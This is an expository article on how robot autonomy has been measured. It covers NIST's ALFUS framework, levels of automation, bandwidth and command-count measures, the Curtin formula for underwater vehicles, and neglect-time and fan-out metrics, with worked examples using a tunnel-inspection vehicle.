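# Measuring Robot Autonomy: Supervision Bandwidth, the NIST ALFUS Framework and Their Limits

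## What a measure of robot autonomy is for

Robot autonomy is the degree to which a robot can carry out its work without a person directing it. Drones, underwater vehicles, factory arms and self-driving cars differ widely in autonomy, and for more than three decades engineers, armed forces and regulators have tried to express the difference as a level or a number. One family of measures counts the help a robot needs from people. An early version, from 1991, rates a robot as more autonomous if it receives fewer commands and sends out less data for interpretation. Another approach, the ALFUS framework (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats autonomy as a system's own ability to sense, plan and act toward assigned goals, and adds ratings for the difficulty of the mission and its surroundings. *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification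 Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Gyagenda and Roth, 2023) still describes matching what a task requires with what an autonomous robot can do as an open challenge.

### Unmanned systems, supervision and the four modes

An unmanned system is a powered machine with no operator aboard that acts on the physical world to carry out assigned tasks. This definition follows NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008), a glossary that a working group of government engineers and contractors compiled. The group chose "powered" to exclude passive mechanisms, and "physical" to exclude a desktop computer running unrelated software. It also excluded missiles, rockets and artillery. An unmanned system can be stationary, like a ground sensor, but nearly all the machines in this literature move, and most writers call them robots.

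Supervision is everything a person outside the robot does to direct, correct or approve its actions while it works. An account of supervisory control from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society divides the supervisor's work into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. Several of these activities leave little trace in a log of commands. For example, an operator who watches a screen for an hour without touching anything is supervising the whole time. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes the jobs that automation had created by then as ones with very high responsibility and very little to do.

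NIST distinguishes four modes of operation, and one machine can switch between all of them. An example is a small tracked vehicle that looks for cracks in the wall of a drainage tunnel.

Under remote control, the operator stands at the tunnel mouth with a hand controller and watches the vehicle directly. The vehicle takes no initiative, and the operator can no longer drive it once it rounds a bend. Under teleoperation, the operator sits in a van and steers using the vehicle's camera, either by controlling the tracks directly or by continuously setting small goals ("two metres forward, now turn left"). In semi-autonomous operation, the operator marks a stretch of wall on a map. The vehicle drives there on its own, avoids debris and takes photographs, but stops and signals for help if standing water blocks the way. In fully autonomous operation, the operator assigns the mission, "inspect the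 tunnel and come back", and the vehicle completes it without human intervention, replanning its route if it meets rubble.

People still choose the mission of a vehicle that is fully autonomous in this sense, and the vehicle has to cope only within a defined scope, but it must be able to adapt. The working group discussed whether to add a mode for scripted machines, which play back a stored sequence of actions without adjusting to changes, and its draft definition placed them outside the modes. A vehicle that repeats a recorded drive through an empty tunnel is therefore not fully autonomous by NIST's definition, even though it needs no help.

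The modes are a poor measure of autonomy for two further reasons. Moving from remote control to teleoperation mostly changes what the operator can see, and may not change what the vehicle can do. And "semi-autonomous" covers everything from a vehicle that needs approval every few seconds to one that needs help once a week.

A mode also describes how someone is using a robot at a given time, which may be much less than the robot could do. NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2007), the companion volume on the framework's models, therefore keeps modes of operation distinct from levels of autonomy. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* describes a kitchen assistance system, controlled by eye tracking and brain signals, that runs in three configurations with very different amounts of supervision. In the first, users steer the robot around the kitchen.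 In the second, they pick a landmark and the robot drives there. In the third, they choose only a food or drink and the robot does the rest.

### Who needs a measure

Buyers need a measure of autonomy to write requirements. When the ALFUS working group began in 2003, it chose the US Army's Future Combat Systems programme as its first partner because, according to NIST, the programme had the Defense Department's largest family of robots expected to become more autonomous, and its engineers had reached the stage where they needed definitions of autonomy. If a city asks for a "semi-autonomous" tunnel vehicle, a supplier can meet the contract with a machine that stops every two metres. The city would do better to specify the type of tunnel and how much operator time it will pay for.

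A tester instead has to compare machines that different teams built for different purposes. Suppose one vehicle needed three interventions in a dry concrete pipe and another needed five in a flooded brick one. The tester can't tell from the counts alone which is more autonomous. The tester also needs a description of the demands of the task and its setting that is precise enough for two assessors to apply it the same way.

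A regulator decides whether a machine may operate, where, and under whose supervision. According to Gyagenda and Roth, the uses of autonomy measures include operator training and licensing, judging a technology's maturity, and defining the conditions in which a robot may work. They argue that sound regulation of autonomous systems depends on tools for quantifying autonomy. That seems too strong as a general rule, since a regulator can set a limit on collisions or stopping distance without measuring autonomy. It's more plausible when the rule is about supervision, for example whether one person may oversee ten vehicles.

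One number may not serve all three. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting a clinical robot's autonomy along four linked dimensions: what the robot can sense, plan or execute; what its software can recommend; how far the work can proceed without continuous input; and who approves risky actions and remains accountable. It warns that a single label would hide differences that matter to a hospital.

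### Sheridan and Verplank's levels of automation

Many later autonomy scales grew out of research on undersea machines. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control remote underwater vehicles, especially their arms and sensors, and how that control varies with the degree of automation. At the time nobody could build a robot to do one-off underwater jobs alone, but computers had become small and cheap enough to take over parts of those jobs. An operator of one experimental arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could record the motions and force limits for unscrewing a nut, then replay the whole sequence by pressing one button, so neither "manual" nor "automatic" usefully describes the arm.

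According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed their levels of automation to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. The review *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture* applies a ten-point scale in this tradition to farm robots. At level 1, a human carries out the entire function. At level 4, the robot suggests a course of action, but the human is free to choose another. At level 6, the robot announces its decision and acts on it unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. At level 10, the robot decides and acts autonomously.

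If the operator of the tunnel vehicle does nothing, the vehicle does not act on its suggestion at level 4, but at level 6 it moves. A level 6 vehicle might therefore receive almost no commands and still require someone to pay attention throughout, in case a veto is needed. Commands and attention are both forms of supervision, and reducing one does not necessarily reduce the other.

The scale rates a single function, but a robot has several. The agricultural review follows a later analysis by Parasuraman and colleagues, which separates acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out an action, and allows a different level of automation at each stage. The tunnel vehicle might collect and sort its photographs without help while an engineer decides where it goes next. A single level for that vehicle would therefore describe only one stage or blend several.

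Critics complained that the levels gave no guidance on how to design a system, but *Modeling Human–System Interaction* points out that Sheridan and Verplank never intended them to. A more important limitation for measurement is that the levels describe how work is divided between human and machine, but not how difficult the work is. A vehicle that rolls down a clean, straight pipe and one that picks its way through a collapsed tunnel could both be at level 10.

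### What the numbers allow

The levels on such a ladder are numbered, but the type of scale determines whether it makes sense to average them or to say that level 8 is twice level 4. The standard classification of scales comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) distinguishes nominal scales, whose numbers are only names (as on football shirts), from three kinds that carry more information.

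| Scale | What the numbers carry | Everyday example | Arithmetic that makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order only | Hardness of minerals | Ranking, median |
| Interval | Order and equal steps | Temperature in Celsius | Also differences and means |
| Ratio | Equal steps and a true zero | Length, counts | Also ratios and percentages |

*S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces Stevens's own examples of minerals, temperature and length. Scratching one mineral with another shows which is harder but not by how much. On the Celsius scale, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 50 and 68, and the second is no longer double the first. A four-metre pole is twice as long as a two-metre one, whether they are measured in metres or feet.

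Averaging ordinal ratings is risky because the result can depend on the numbers chosen for the levels. Suppose an assessor rates two robots on three tasks, using a scale from 1 to 4. Robot A scores 2, 2 and 4, and robot B scores 3, 3 and 3. The averages are about 2.7 and 3, so B seems more autonomous. If the assessor then decides that the top level is far above the others and relabels it 10, A's average rises to about 4.7 and A seems more autonomous, although neither the robots nor the order of the levels has changed. The medians, 2 for A and 3 for B, are the same under both labellings.

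NIST states that the steps between ALFUS levels are not defined as linear. It suggests that the gaps should be reasonably even at low levels, where the technology is ready, but could be significantly larger at high levels, where it isn't. An average of such levels therefore depends heavily on how someone chose to number them.

Counts and durations can be compared as ratios. Ten commands are twice as many as five, for example, but applying that ratio to autonomy requires a further argument. If a software update halves the number of commands that the tunnel vehicle needs, whether the vehicle is now twice as autonomous depends, among other things, on whether the remaining commands are as simple as the ones that disappeared.

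Some statisticians reject Stevens's scheme as a set of rules. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that its current users, including designers of statistical software, have not dealt with criticisms as old as the scheme and ignore decades of later work on data analysis. The case of the two robots doesn't depend on that dispute, because a ranking that reverses under an equally defensible set of labels reflects the choice of labels.

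### When the measure becomes a target

Even a correctly calculated measure can become unreliable once something depends on it. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops measuring well when it becomes a target. A measure usually stands in for something harder to observe, and it works as long as the two move together. Once people gain from a better number, they look for the easiest way to get one, which may not improve what the number is meant to measure.

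Gyagenda and Roth apply the law to California's disengagement rate, which tracks how often a person has to take over from a self-driving car's automated control. They point out that a company can lower the rate by choosing its test routes, the time of day, the duration or the weather, and still report only true figures. They argue from incentives and don't show that any company has done this, but the incentive is clear, and a supplier of the tunnel vehicle would have it too if paid for a low number of interventions. The supplier could schedule inspections for the dry season or program the vehicle to skip difficult stretches. Fixing the tunnel, the season and the required coverage in advance would prevent this, so a good description of the task is also a partial defence against gaming.

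Any proposed measure of autonomy therefore raises four questions. Does it count commands, minutes of attention, interventions, or the robot's abilities? Does it describe the task and setting well enough for two assessors to reach the same result? Do its numbers only give a ranking, or are the differences and ratios between them also meaningful? Could someone improve the score without improving the robot?

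## Counting commands and data: the bandwidth measure

Supervision can be counted at the link between a robot and the people outside it, because every remote command crosses that link. Jackson, Williams and Buchan took this approach in *Achieving robot autonomy*, a paper for the third Conference on Military Robotic Applications in 1991. According to Gyagenda and Roth's summary, the paper defines autonomy as a measure of supervision. The fewer external commands a robot needs during operation, and the less data it sends to an external controller for interpretation, the more control it can handle on board and the more autonomous it is. Gyagenda and Roth call this a bandwidth measure, where bandwidth is the amount of data a link can carry per second.

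Under teleoperation, the tunnel vehicle receives a stream of steering commands and sends back video, which the operator searches for cracks. If engineers add software that steers around debris, most of the steering commands stop. If they also add software that recognises cracks, the vehicle can store the video and send only a short list of crack locations. Traffic falls in both directions because a computer in the vehicle now does work that the operator used to do.

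Less traffic implies more control on board only if the job requires a certain amount of control and the robot must supply whatever people don't. That assumption is reasonable for two versions of the same vehicle doing the same job to the same standard. It fails if one version does less of the job, because a vehicle that turns back at the first obstacle also needs very few commands.

### Where the link is the real limit

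The measure makes most sense where communication is scarce. Gage's *Telerobotic Requirements for Sensing, Navigation, and Communications*, a 1994 paper from a US Navy research centre, describes the spectrum from teleoperation to autonomy as a trade-off. Builders can provide enough bandwidth for a remote person to navigate and control the vehicle, or enough on-board sensing and processing for the vehicle to do this itself. Both options had hard limits at the time, because video often couldn't get through without a line of sight, and software couldn't reliably follow a paved road when clouds and shadows changed the light. If bandwidth and on-board processing can substitute for each other, then counting bits on the link indirectly estimates how much the vehicle does for itself.

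Video dominates the traffic because people steer by sight. Gage mentions attempts to send video at a reduced frame rate over an army tactical radio link of 16,000 to 64,000 bits per second. One minute of video at the higher rate is 3.84 million bits. Acoustic links, which send data through water as sound, are much slower at long range. Hydro International's *Underwater Communications and the Level of Autonomy of AUVs* (autonomous underwater vehicles) gives a typical rate of a few hundred bits per second over tens of kilometres. The table shows how long each link would take to send that minute of video, assuming 300 bits per second for the acoustic link.

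| Link | Data rate, bits per second | Time to send the video | Source for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater optical, 100 yards | 100 million | 0.04 seconds | Gage |
| Army tactical radio | 16,000 to 64,000 | 1 to 4 minutes | Gage |
| Underwater acoustic, 4 nautical miles | About 20,000 | About 3 minutes | Gage |
| Underwater acoustic, tens of kilometres | A few hundred | About 3.6 hours | Hydro International |

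Gage's rates are more than thirty years old, but better electronics can't remove the physical limits on sending data through water. As Hydro International explains, signal loss in water increases with frequency, so long-range systems have only a few kilohertz to work with. Variations in the speed of sound and clouds of bubbles near the surface also cause dropouts. Signals are also delayed, because sound travels only about 1.5 kilometres per second in seawater. An operator 15 kilometres away would see an obstacle ten seconds late, and the command to avoid it would take another ten seconds to reach the vehicle.

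A vehicle on such a link has to operate mostly on its own. *AUV Intelligence*, a page from the US ocean agency NOAA, compares underwater vehicles to the robots on Mars, since both have to work without a physical connection to an operator. Military users may want even less contact than the link allows, because a transmission can give away a vehicle's position and an enemy can jam the reply. The British government's *Competition document* for the Royal Navy's autonomous underwater capability asks for a system that can gather intelligence covertly and operate independently for at least three months, up to 3,000 nautical miles from where it was launched. Whether a vehicle can do that job depends largely on how many messages it needs.

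Digney (2002) makes a similar argument about land vehicles in *Telematic and Shared Control of Military Land Vehicles*. He writes that communication problems had limited the usefulness of teleoperated military vehicles and that more autonomy on board reduces the need to communicate. He adds that machine intelligence was not yet good enough for extreme situations, and proposes that operator and vehicle share control. His argument supports only the claim that more autonomy allows less communication. The bandwidth measure relies on the converse, that less communication indicates more autonomy.

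### Needing little help and getting little help

Inferring high autonomy from a low count is risky because a robot that got little help may have needed more. Marine Technology News, a trade publication, contrasts underwater missions that send about 30 bytes every few minutes with aerial drones that send high-definition video. Most of that gap comes from the difference between water and air. If operators had a video link to the underwater vehicle, they would probably use it, which would raise the vehicle's count without any change to its software.

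Gage describes a case where the cost of the link favors less autonomy instead of more. A heavy underwater machine may need a cable for power, and adding a high-bandwidth data line to that cable costs little, so teleoperation may be the cheaper design. A bandwidth measure would then rate the machine as barely autonomous. That rating accurately describes how people use the machine, but it reveals little about what its computers could do without the data line.

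Adding on-board ability can also leave the number of commands almost unchanged. Gage describes two supervisory control systems. In one, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the operator marks a path on a single video frame and the vehicle follows it, using its own sensors to avoid obstacles. This replaces a long stretch of steering, so traffic drops a lot. In the other, a Navy system, the operator drives continuously, but the vehicle modifies the driving commands when its sensors detect an obstacle. The operator may send as many commands as before, even though the vehicle has taken over an important part of the control.

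Counting outgoing data can also give odd results. *Remote Awareness of Image Quality for Multiweek Shore Launched AUV Surveys* describes a 21-day campaign in which a vehicle photographed the seafloor at three sites up to 170 kilometres from shore. The vehicle assessed its own images and sent a quality score by satellite when it surfaced, so people on shore could find out whether the pictures were usable without receiving them. The 1991 idea works well for comparing this vehicle with one that sends its pictures. But the measure would rate a vehicle that never checked its pictures as even more autonomous, because it would have sent less data.

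Testers can remove some of these problems by giving every vehicle the same link and telling operators to step in only when they have to. The count then comes much closer to measuring how much help each vehicle needs. This is hard to do for vehicles already at sea, because their logs reflect whatever link they had.

### The formula for underwater vehicles

Curtin and colleagues offered a formula in *Autonomous Underwater Vehicles: Trends and Transformations* (2005). It uses the make-up of the traffic and the time in contact. Gyagenda and Roth write it with negative exponents. With the fractions turned upside down to remove the minus signs, and A for autonomy, it is:

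$$A = C \, (B_T / B_C)^i \, (T_T / T_C)^j$$

Here $B_C$ is the number of control bits, $B_T$ the total message size, $T_C$ the time in contact and $T_T$ the total mission time. $C$, $i$ and $j$ are constants. If $i$ and $j$ are positive, a smaller share of control bits or less time in contact gives a higher score.

Suppose all three constants are 1. A vehicle exchanges 100 bits, of which 10 are control bits, and is in contact for a fifth of its mission. The first fraction is 100/10, or 10. The second is 5, because the mission is five times as long as the contact. The score is their product, 50.

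If the vehicle sends 180 bits of other data instead of 90 in the same contact time, the total is 190 bits, the first factor becomes 19, and the score rises to 95. If the extra 90 bits are sensor readings that someone on shore has to interpret, the 1991 definition would instead rate the vehicle as less autonomous.

A robot sends some data because it can't proceed until a person has interpreted that data, such as a picture of an obstacle sent with a request for instructions. Other data is the product of the mission, such as a temperature profile for an oceanographer. It makes sense to count the first kind as supervision, while a vehicle that delivers plenty of the second kind with few instructions is doing well. But the formula has a single term for total message size, so it can't separate the two kinds, and neither can a simple count of outgoing bits.

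The rise to 95 also depends on contact time staying the same. Suppose instead that the vehicle is in contact only while data is flowing, at a fixed rate of $R$ bits per second. Then contact time equals $B_T / R$, and with all the constants at 1 the total message size cancels:

$$A = \frac{B_T}{B_C} \cdot \frac{T_T}{B_T / R} = \frac{R \, T_T}{B_C}$$

Doubling the other data now makes contact 1.9 times as long, but the score stays at 50. This version depends on control bits per unit of mission time, which is close to the first half of the 1991 idea. But it also depends on $R$, so a modem that is twice as fast doubles the score of an otherwise identical vehicle, because the same messages take half as long.

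The formula works least well for vehicles that rarely communicate, even though they are the strongest argument for counting bandwidth. If control bits are always a tenth of the traffic on a ten-day mission, two days of contact give a score of 50, one hour gives 2,400, one minute gives 144,000 and one second gives 8.64 million. The score grows without limit as contact time approaches zero. At zero contact the formula requires a division by zero, and if there are no messages at all, the control share is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The vehicle in the Royal Navy's competition, at its most covert, would have no score. A vehicle whose antenna broke just after launch would have an enormous score whether or not it returned home.

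Continuous video can give a vehicle a high score even when an operator steers it the whole time. Suppose the operator sends ten 8-bit commands per second while watching video at 64,000 bits per second. The commands take up 80 of the 64,080 bits sent each second, so the first factor is 801. Contact lasts for the entire mission, so the second factor is 1. The formula gives this fully teleoperated vehicle a score sixteen times that of the vehicle that spends four fifths of its mission alone, and a sharper camera would raise the score further. Leaving video out of the total message size would require a rule for which data counts, and the score would depend on that rule.

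Gyagenda and Roth list the formula among the ratio-scale measures, which should allow statements like "twice as autonomous". With positive exponents, however, its lowest possible value is $C$, not zero, and the size of every ratio depends on the exponents. The exponents can also change the ranking. Vehicle A has a control share of 1/10 and contact for half its mission, and vehicle B has a control share of 1/3 and contact for a fifth. With both exponents at 1, A scores 20 and B scores 15. With $j$ at 2 and the other exponent still at 1, A scores 40 and B scores 75. An engineer could choose the exponents to match expert judgements of which vehicles are more autonomous, but the scores would then depend mostly on those judgements.

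### Commands of unequal importance

One of Gyagenda and Roth's two objections to the 1991 measure is that it treats all commands as equally important to the task, which they say is generally true only for very simple tasks.

The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) explains that even highly autonomous systems need people to set objectives and rules of engagement, help interpret sensor information, diagnose problems and authorise the use of weapons. Authorising a weapon can be a single yes or no, which takes one bit, while turning a camera a few degrees can easily take eight. The camera movement would then count as eight times as much supervision if measured in bits, but the same amount if measured in commands.

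The problem probably gets worse as robots improve. Designers tend to automate routine decisions first, so the remaining commands are more likely to be the difficult or dangerous ones. If a new version of the tunnel vehicle needs 5 commands instead of 500, and those 5 decide whether it enters a flooded section, the hundredfold drop greatly overstates how much control people have given up.

An assessor could try to repair this by weighting each command, for example by how much the chance of success would drop if nobody had sent it, but these weights don't add up to the commands' combined effect. Suppose an operator steers the vehicle through a bend with 1,000 small corrections. If one goes missing, the next makes up for it, so each correction's weight is close to zero, and so is their sum. Yet if all 1,000 go missing, the vehicle hits the wall. The sum is too high in a task where every one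 of 20 commands is essential, because each command gets the full weight of the mission and the total is 20 times that weight.

Engineers already rank messages for transmission. Schneider's thesis, *Advances in integrating autonomy with acoustic communications for intelligent networks*, presents software for underwater vehicles that queues messages by overall importance and by how soon they go out of date. Such priorities are enough to decide what a slow modem should send first, but they wouldn't be enough to measure autonomy because they form only an ordinal scale. Each system's designers also set the priorities themselves, so a supplier could make its vehicle look better by giving most commands a low priority.

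It may be better to report separate counts of the commands that set goals, approve dangerous actions and correct mistakes than to report a single total. Separate counts show the difference between steering a robot and authorising its actions, but they don't rank two robots when one needs fewer corrections and the other needs fewer approvals.

### How much information a command carries

Gyagenda and Roth's other objection is that commands can differ in entropy and in how they represent knowledge, so that one command carries more information than another. Entropy, in information theory, is the average amount of information in a message from a given source. If there are several possible commands and each has probability $p$, the entropy in bits is:

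$$H = -\sum p \log_2 p$$

If an operator chooses from eight equally likely commands, three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the choice, and the formula gives 3 bits per command. If instead 93 per cent of the commands are "carry on" and each of the other seven makes up 1 per cent, most commands are easy to guess, and the entropy is only about 0.56 bits per command. A log of 1,000 commands would therefore carry 3,000 bits of information in the first case and about 560 in the second.

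The choice of unit matters just as much when commands differ in length. One vehicle might receive 1,000 steering commands of 8 bits each, and another a single route of 8,000 bits, such as 125 points with two 32-bit coordinates each. The second vehicle receives a thousandth as much supervision as the first if we count commands, but the same amount if we count bits.

Rating the two vehicles as equal seems wrong. The vehicle with the route has to keep itself on course between the points, and its operator can leave after sending the route, while the steered vehicle needs someone to look at the latest picture before each command. But the factor of 1,000 is no better justified. If the operator had sent the 125 points as separate messages before the start, the factor would fall to 8, even though the vehicle would do exactly the same thing.

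The example also shows why it was sensible for Jackson, Williams and Buchan to count traffic in both directions. Ten steering commands per second need only 80 bits per second, which a long-range acoustic link can carry. The link cannot carry the operator's video, and the delay would make steering by video dangerous anyway. Counting only commands would make the two vehicles look alike, because most of the difference between them is in the data sent back to the operator.

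Raw bit counts from two teams are comparable only if both use equally good encoders. If every team encoded its messages as compactly as possible, the count would no longer depend on wasteful formats. Schneider combined an entropy encoder, which gives short codes to likely values, with a model that predicts the vehicle's state, and cut the size of vehicle messages by more than 90 per cent compared with 32-bit numbers. This is very useful on a slow link, but it also means that one team could cut its count tenfold without changing what its vehicle does.

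The same improvement has the opposite effect on the Curtin formula's score. If engineers compress the 90 non-control bits in the earlier example to 9 and contact time doesn't change, the total falls to 19 bits and the score drops from 50 to 9.5. Under the 1991 measure, this would be progress, at least where the data was being sent out for interpretation.

Even perfect compression leaves a deeper problem, because the minimum length of a message depends on the information the receiver already has. Sometimes a short command does reflect the robot's ability. In *An evolutionary strategy for achieving autonomous navigation*, Gage (1998) plans a small robot that soldiers could carry in a backpack. The first version navigates by camera under an operator's oversight, and later versions add scripts for whole missions and commands that refer to meaningful things in the scene. An operator could tell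 a robot that recognises doorways to "go through the second doorway", but would have to spell out the path for a robot that doesn't.

A short command can also rely on work that people did earlier. If programmers store 10,000 complete routes in the tunnel vehicle before it leaves, the operator can select any of them with 14 bits. A vehicle that plays back its route without reacting to anything falls outside NIST's modes of operation, but its traffic looks the same as that of a robot that worked out the route itself. Marine Technology News draws a similar distinction between goal-based planning and simple pre-planned missions, and both may run without commands once the vehicle is under way.

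If the measure also counted data loaded before the mission, it would include the stored routes, but also maps and perhaps the vehicle's entire software, which people wrote too. An assessor would have to decide which of these are instructions for this particular job and which are part of the robot. To do that, the assessor would need a description of the task, which the bandwidth measure doesn't provide.

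### Difficulty and success

Weighting and compression improve the count of help, but they don't measure how hard the job was. Dividing the count by metres or hours makes the figure look fairer, but it still leaves out difficulties such as rubble in a collapsed tunnel.

The bandwidth measure also omits the robot's success at its task, which oceanographers can measure directly. An underwater vehicle moves slowly and has a limited battery, so it reaches the far side of its survey area long after the near side, and the water may change in between. *Performance Metrics for Oceanographic Surveys With Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Willcox, Bellingham and colleagues, 2001) therefore uses survey error and energy as measures of performance. If two vehicles exchanged identical messages with their operators but one produced a far less accurate map, every version of the bandwidth measure would score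 them the same.

Because the measure leaves out success, it also counts against a robot that asks for help. Suppose the tunnel vehicle signals its operator whenever it is less than 90 per cent sure that it can cross a patch of water. If a programmer lowers the threshold to 50 per cent, the vehicle sends fewer requests but probably gets stuck more often. Digney's warning about extreme situations applies here, because the extra messages keep the machine working when its own judgement isn't good enough.

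A fair test would count messages only in missions that met a fixed standard, using the same course, link and encoding. A lower count would then be decent evidence that a vehicle handles more on its own. Setting these conditions would take most of the effort, though. Seven years after the Curtin formula, Insaurralde and Lane's *Autonomy-assessment criteria for underwater vehicles* (2012) still found no common agreement on what to evaluate. Gyagenda and Roth conclude that the degree of supervision is only one part of autonomy, and base their own measure on the abilities a task requires and how well the robot performs them.

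Even as a measure of supervision, the count is incomplete because it leaves out the time an operator spends watching. An operator who watches without intervening sends nothing, and the video takes up the same bandwidth whether or not the operator is paying attention. Researchers have tried to account for time with measures such as neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its operator stops attending to it.

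## Counting operator time and attention

Time-based measures are meant to include the operator attention that a count of commands leaves out. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich argue that a robot is useful if it gets a lot done with little human attention, so they measure its autonomy by how long a person can ignore it.

### From neglect time to fan-out

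The calculation starts from a running estimate of how well the robot is doing its task. For a robot driving to a goal, this could be how fast it approaches the goal. The estimate tends to fall after the operator stops attending to the robot, and Olsen and Goodrich call a plot of this decline a neglect curve. An assessor sets a minimum acceptable level, and neglect time is how long the curve stays above it. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that drives in a given compass direction until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Its neglect time is the average time before it stops, over many starting points and goals.

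The choice of minimum can change which robot looks more autonomous. Suppose vehicle A runs at full speed for 40 seconds and then stops abruptly, while vehicle B slows steadily and stops after 100 seconds. With a minimum of half speed, the neglect time is 40 seconds for A and 50 for B, so B looks more autonomous. Raising the minimum to 80 per cent of full speed leaves A's neglect time at 40 seconds but cuts B's to 20, so A looks more autonomous.

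The other ingredient is interaction effort ($IE$), which is what the operator has to put in to get the robot working well again. If $IE$ and neglect time ($NT$) are both in seconds, three more measures follow:

$$\text{Robot attention demand} = \frac{IE}{IE + NT}$$

$$\text{Free time} = 1 - \text{robot attention demand}$$

$$\text{Fan-out} = \frac{1}{\text{robot attention demand}} = \frac{IE + NT}{IE}$$

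Robot attention demand is the fraction of the operator's time that one robot takes up, and free time is the rest. Fan-out is the estimated number of such robots one person can run at once. A teleoperated robot has almost no neglect time, so its attention demand and fan-out are both close to 1.

Suppose the tunnel vehicle runs for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help. Its attention demand is 20/80, or 0.25, and its fan-out is 4, because the operator can help three other vehicles during the 60 seconds. If neglect time falls to 20 seconds in a tunnel full of rubble, the same vehicle, with the same software and operator, has an attention demand of 0.5 and a fan-out of 2.

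Olsen and Goodrich expect this. In their example, enlarging a field of trees and rocks doesn't change the neglect curve if obstacle density stays the same, but a denser field shifts it. A fan-out of 4 therefore applies only to a particular combination of vehicle, job and tunnel, and a city that buys vehicles based on that number needs to know which tunnel the supplier used.

*Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction*, a 2004 draft by Fong, Kaber and colleagues, recommends neglect tolerance (how a robot's effectiveness declines under neglect) as a general measure of autonomy. But it warns that the measure combines the effects of task complexity, the robot's capability, the interface and the user, so it can't show why a robot needs help. The draft also lists a simpler ratio of operator time to robot time, similar to the ratio of intervention time to mission time in ALFUS. In its example,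 an operator spends 5 minutes entering a plan that keeps a robot driving for an hour, a ratio of 1 to 12. In Olsen and Goodrich's terms, that robot has an attention demand of 5/65, or about 0.08, and a fan-out of 13.

Fan-out can rise without any change to the robot. If better controls cut the tunnel vehicle's 20 seconds of help to 10, its fan-out in the clear tunnel goes from 4 to 7. A more intelligent robot can also take more of the operator's attention. Olsen and Goodrich describe a hypothetical robot that reasons from instructions in formal logic. It might run unattended for much longer, but writing the instructions could take so long that attention demand rises. If neglect time doubled to 120 seconds and interaction effort tripled to 60, attention demand would go from 0.25 to 0.33.

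Olsen and Goodrich also point out that driving more slowly lengthens a robot's neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Suppose the tunnel vehicle travels at 1 metre per second and covers 60 metres between stops. At half the speed, its neglect time is 120 seconds and its fan-out is 7. But the vehicle still covers only 60 metres of tunnel for each 20 seconds of help, so an operator running seven slow vehicles inspects exactly as much per hour as one running four fast ones, and the city has paid for three more vehicles. A supplier who wanted a better score would find it much easier to slow the vehicle down than to improve its navigation software.

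### The trouble with timing a thought

Interaction effort is harder to measure than neglect time. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing which robot to help, working out its situation, planning what it should do and expressing the plan through the controls. Most of this is thinking, and a log of mouse clicks can't show whether an operator is thinking about the robot or daydreaming. They therefore replace interaction time with a unitless "effort", which helps designers but is useful only for comparing interfaces. Their formulas nevertheless add effort to neglect time, which makes sense only if both are in seconds.

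They suggest estimating interaction effort indirectly, by giving the operator a second task to do whenever the robot doesn't need attention. If an operator solves 40 sums in ten minutes with no robot to look after and 30 while running the tunnel vehicle, roughly 30/40, or 0.75, of the operator's time is free. With a neglect time of 60 seconds, interaction effort is 60 × 0.25/0.75, or 20 seconds. This assumes that the operator loses no time switching between the sums and the robot, and works equally fast in both conditions.

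An assessor can also calculate interaction effort from an observed fan-out, as $NT/(\text{fan-out} - 1)$, but can't then use the result to predict fan-out, because it was calculated from fan-out in the first place.

### How performance falls under neglect

A single neglect time does not show how a robot's performance declines during neglect, and it applies to only one setting. In *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface* (2003), Crandall and Goodrich instead estimate expected performance from the time since the operator turned away and the complexity of the surroundings. They measure the interface by how quickly performance recovers once the operator returns.

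In their experiment, 40 people guided simulated robots through mazes in 120 ten-minute sessions. Participants steered with a joystick, told the robot what to do at the next intersection, or placed a trail of markers on a map for it to follow. Between turns, the software gave them a second robot or two-digit sums, so that each robot spent some time without attention. Performance was the speed at which the robot approached its goal, divided by the speed possible at full throttle on the best route, so a robot driving the wrong way scored below zero.

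Performance fell with both neglect and complexity under all three forms of control, but at different rates. Joystick control raised a robot's performance within a few seconds, about ten seconds sooner than the others, but performance collapsed almost as soon as the operator looked away. Robots following markers kept performing well for much longer than the others. Crandall and Goodrich calculated how often an operator would have to return to keep performance above half of its peak, and markers needed the least frequent attention. Performance fell most with maze complexity when operators gave instructions at intersections. In simple mazes, these instructions gave better performance than markers but took more of the operator's time, so the better choice there depends on how busy the operator is.

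This method partly describes the setting, because it reports performance at a stated level of complexity. The complexity score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the number of branching paths with the amount of clutter. Two of the mazes averaged 0.216 and 0.373 under joystick control. However, the software estimates clutter partly from how often the robot changes direction and speed. A robot that changes course and speed needlessly in an easy corridor could therefore raise the corridor's complexity score, making its poor performance seem partly due to the setting.

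Crandall and Goodrich acknowledge that the score varies slightly with the form of control, though they found it similar across the three. But all three used the same simulated robot and obstacle-avoidance method, so the result doesn't show that a maze would get the same score with robots from two different suppliers. For tasks other than navigation, Crandall and Goodrich leave the choice of complexity measure to the system's designer.

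### Teams of two to eight robots

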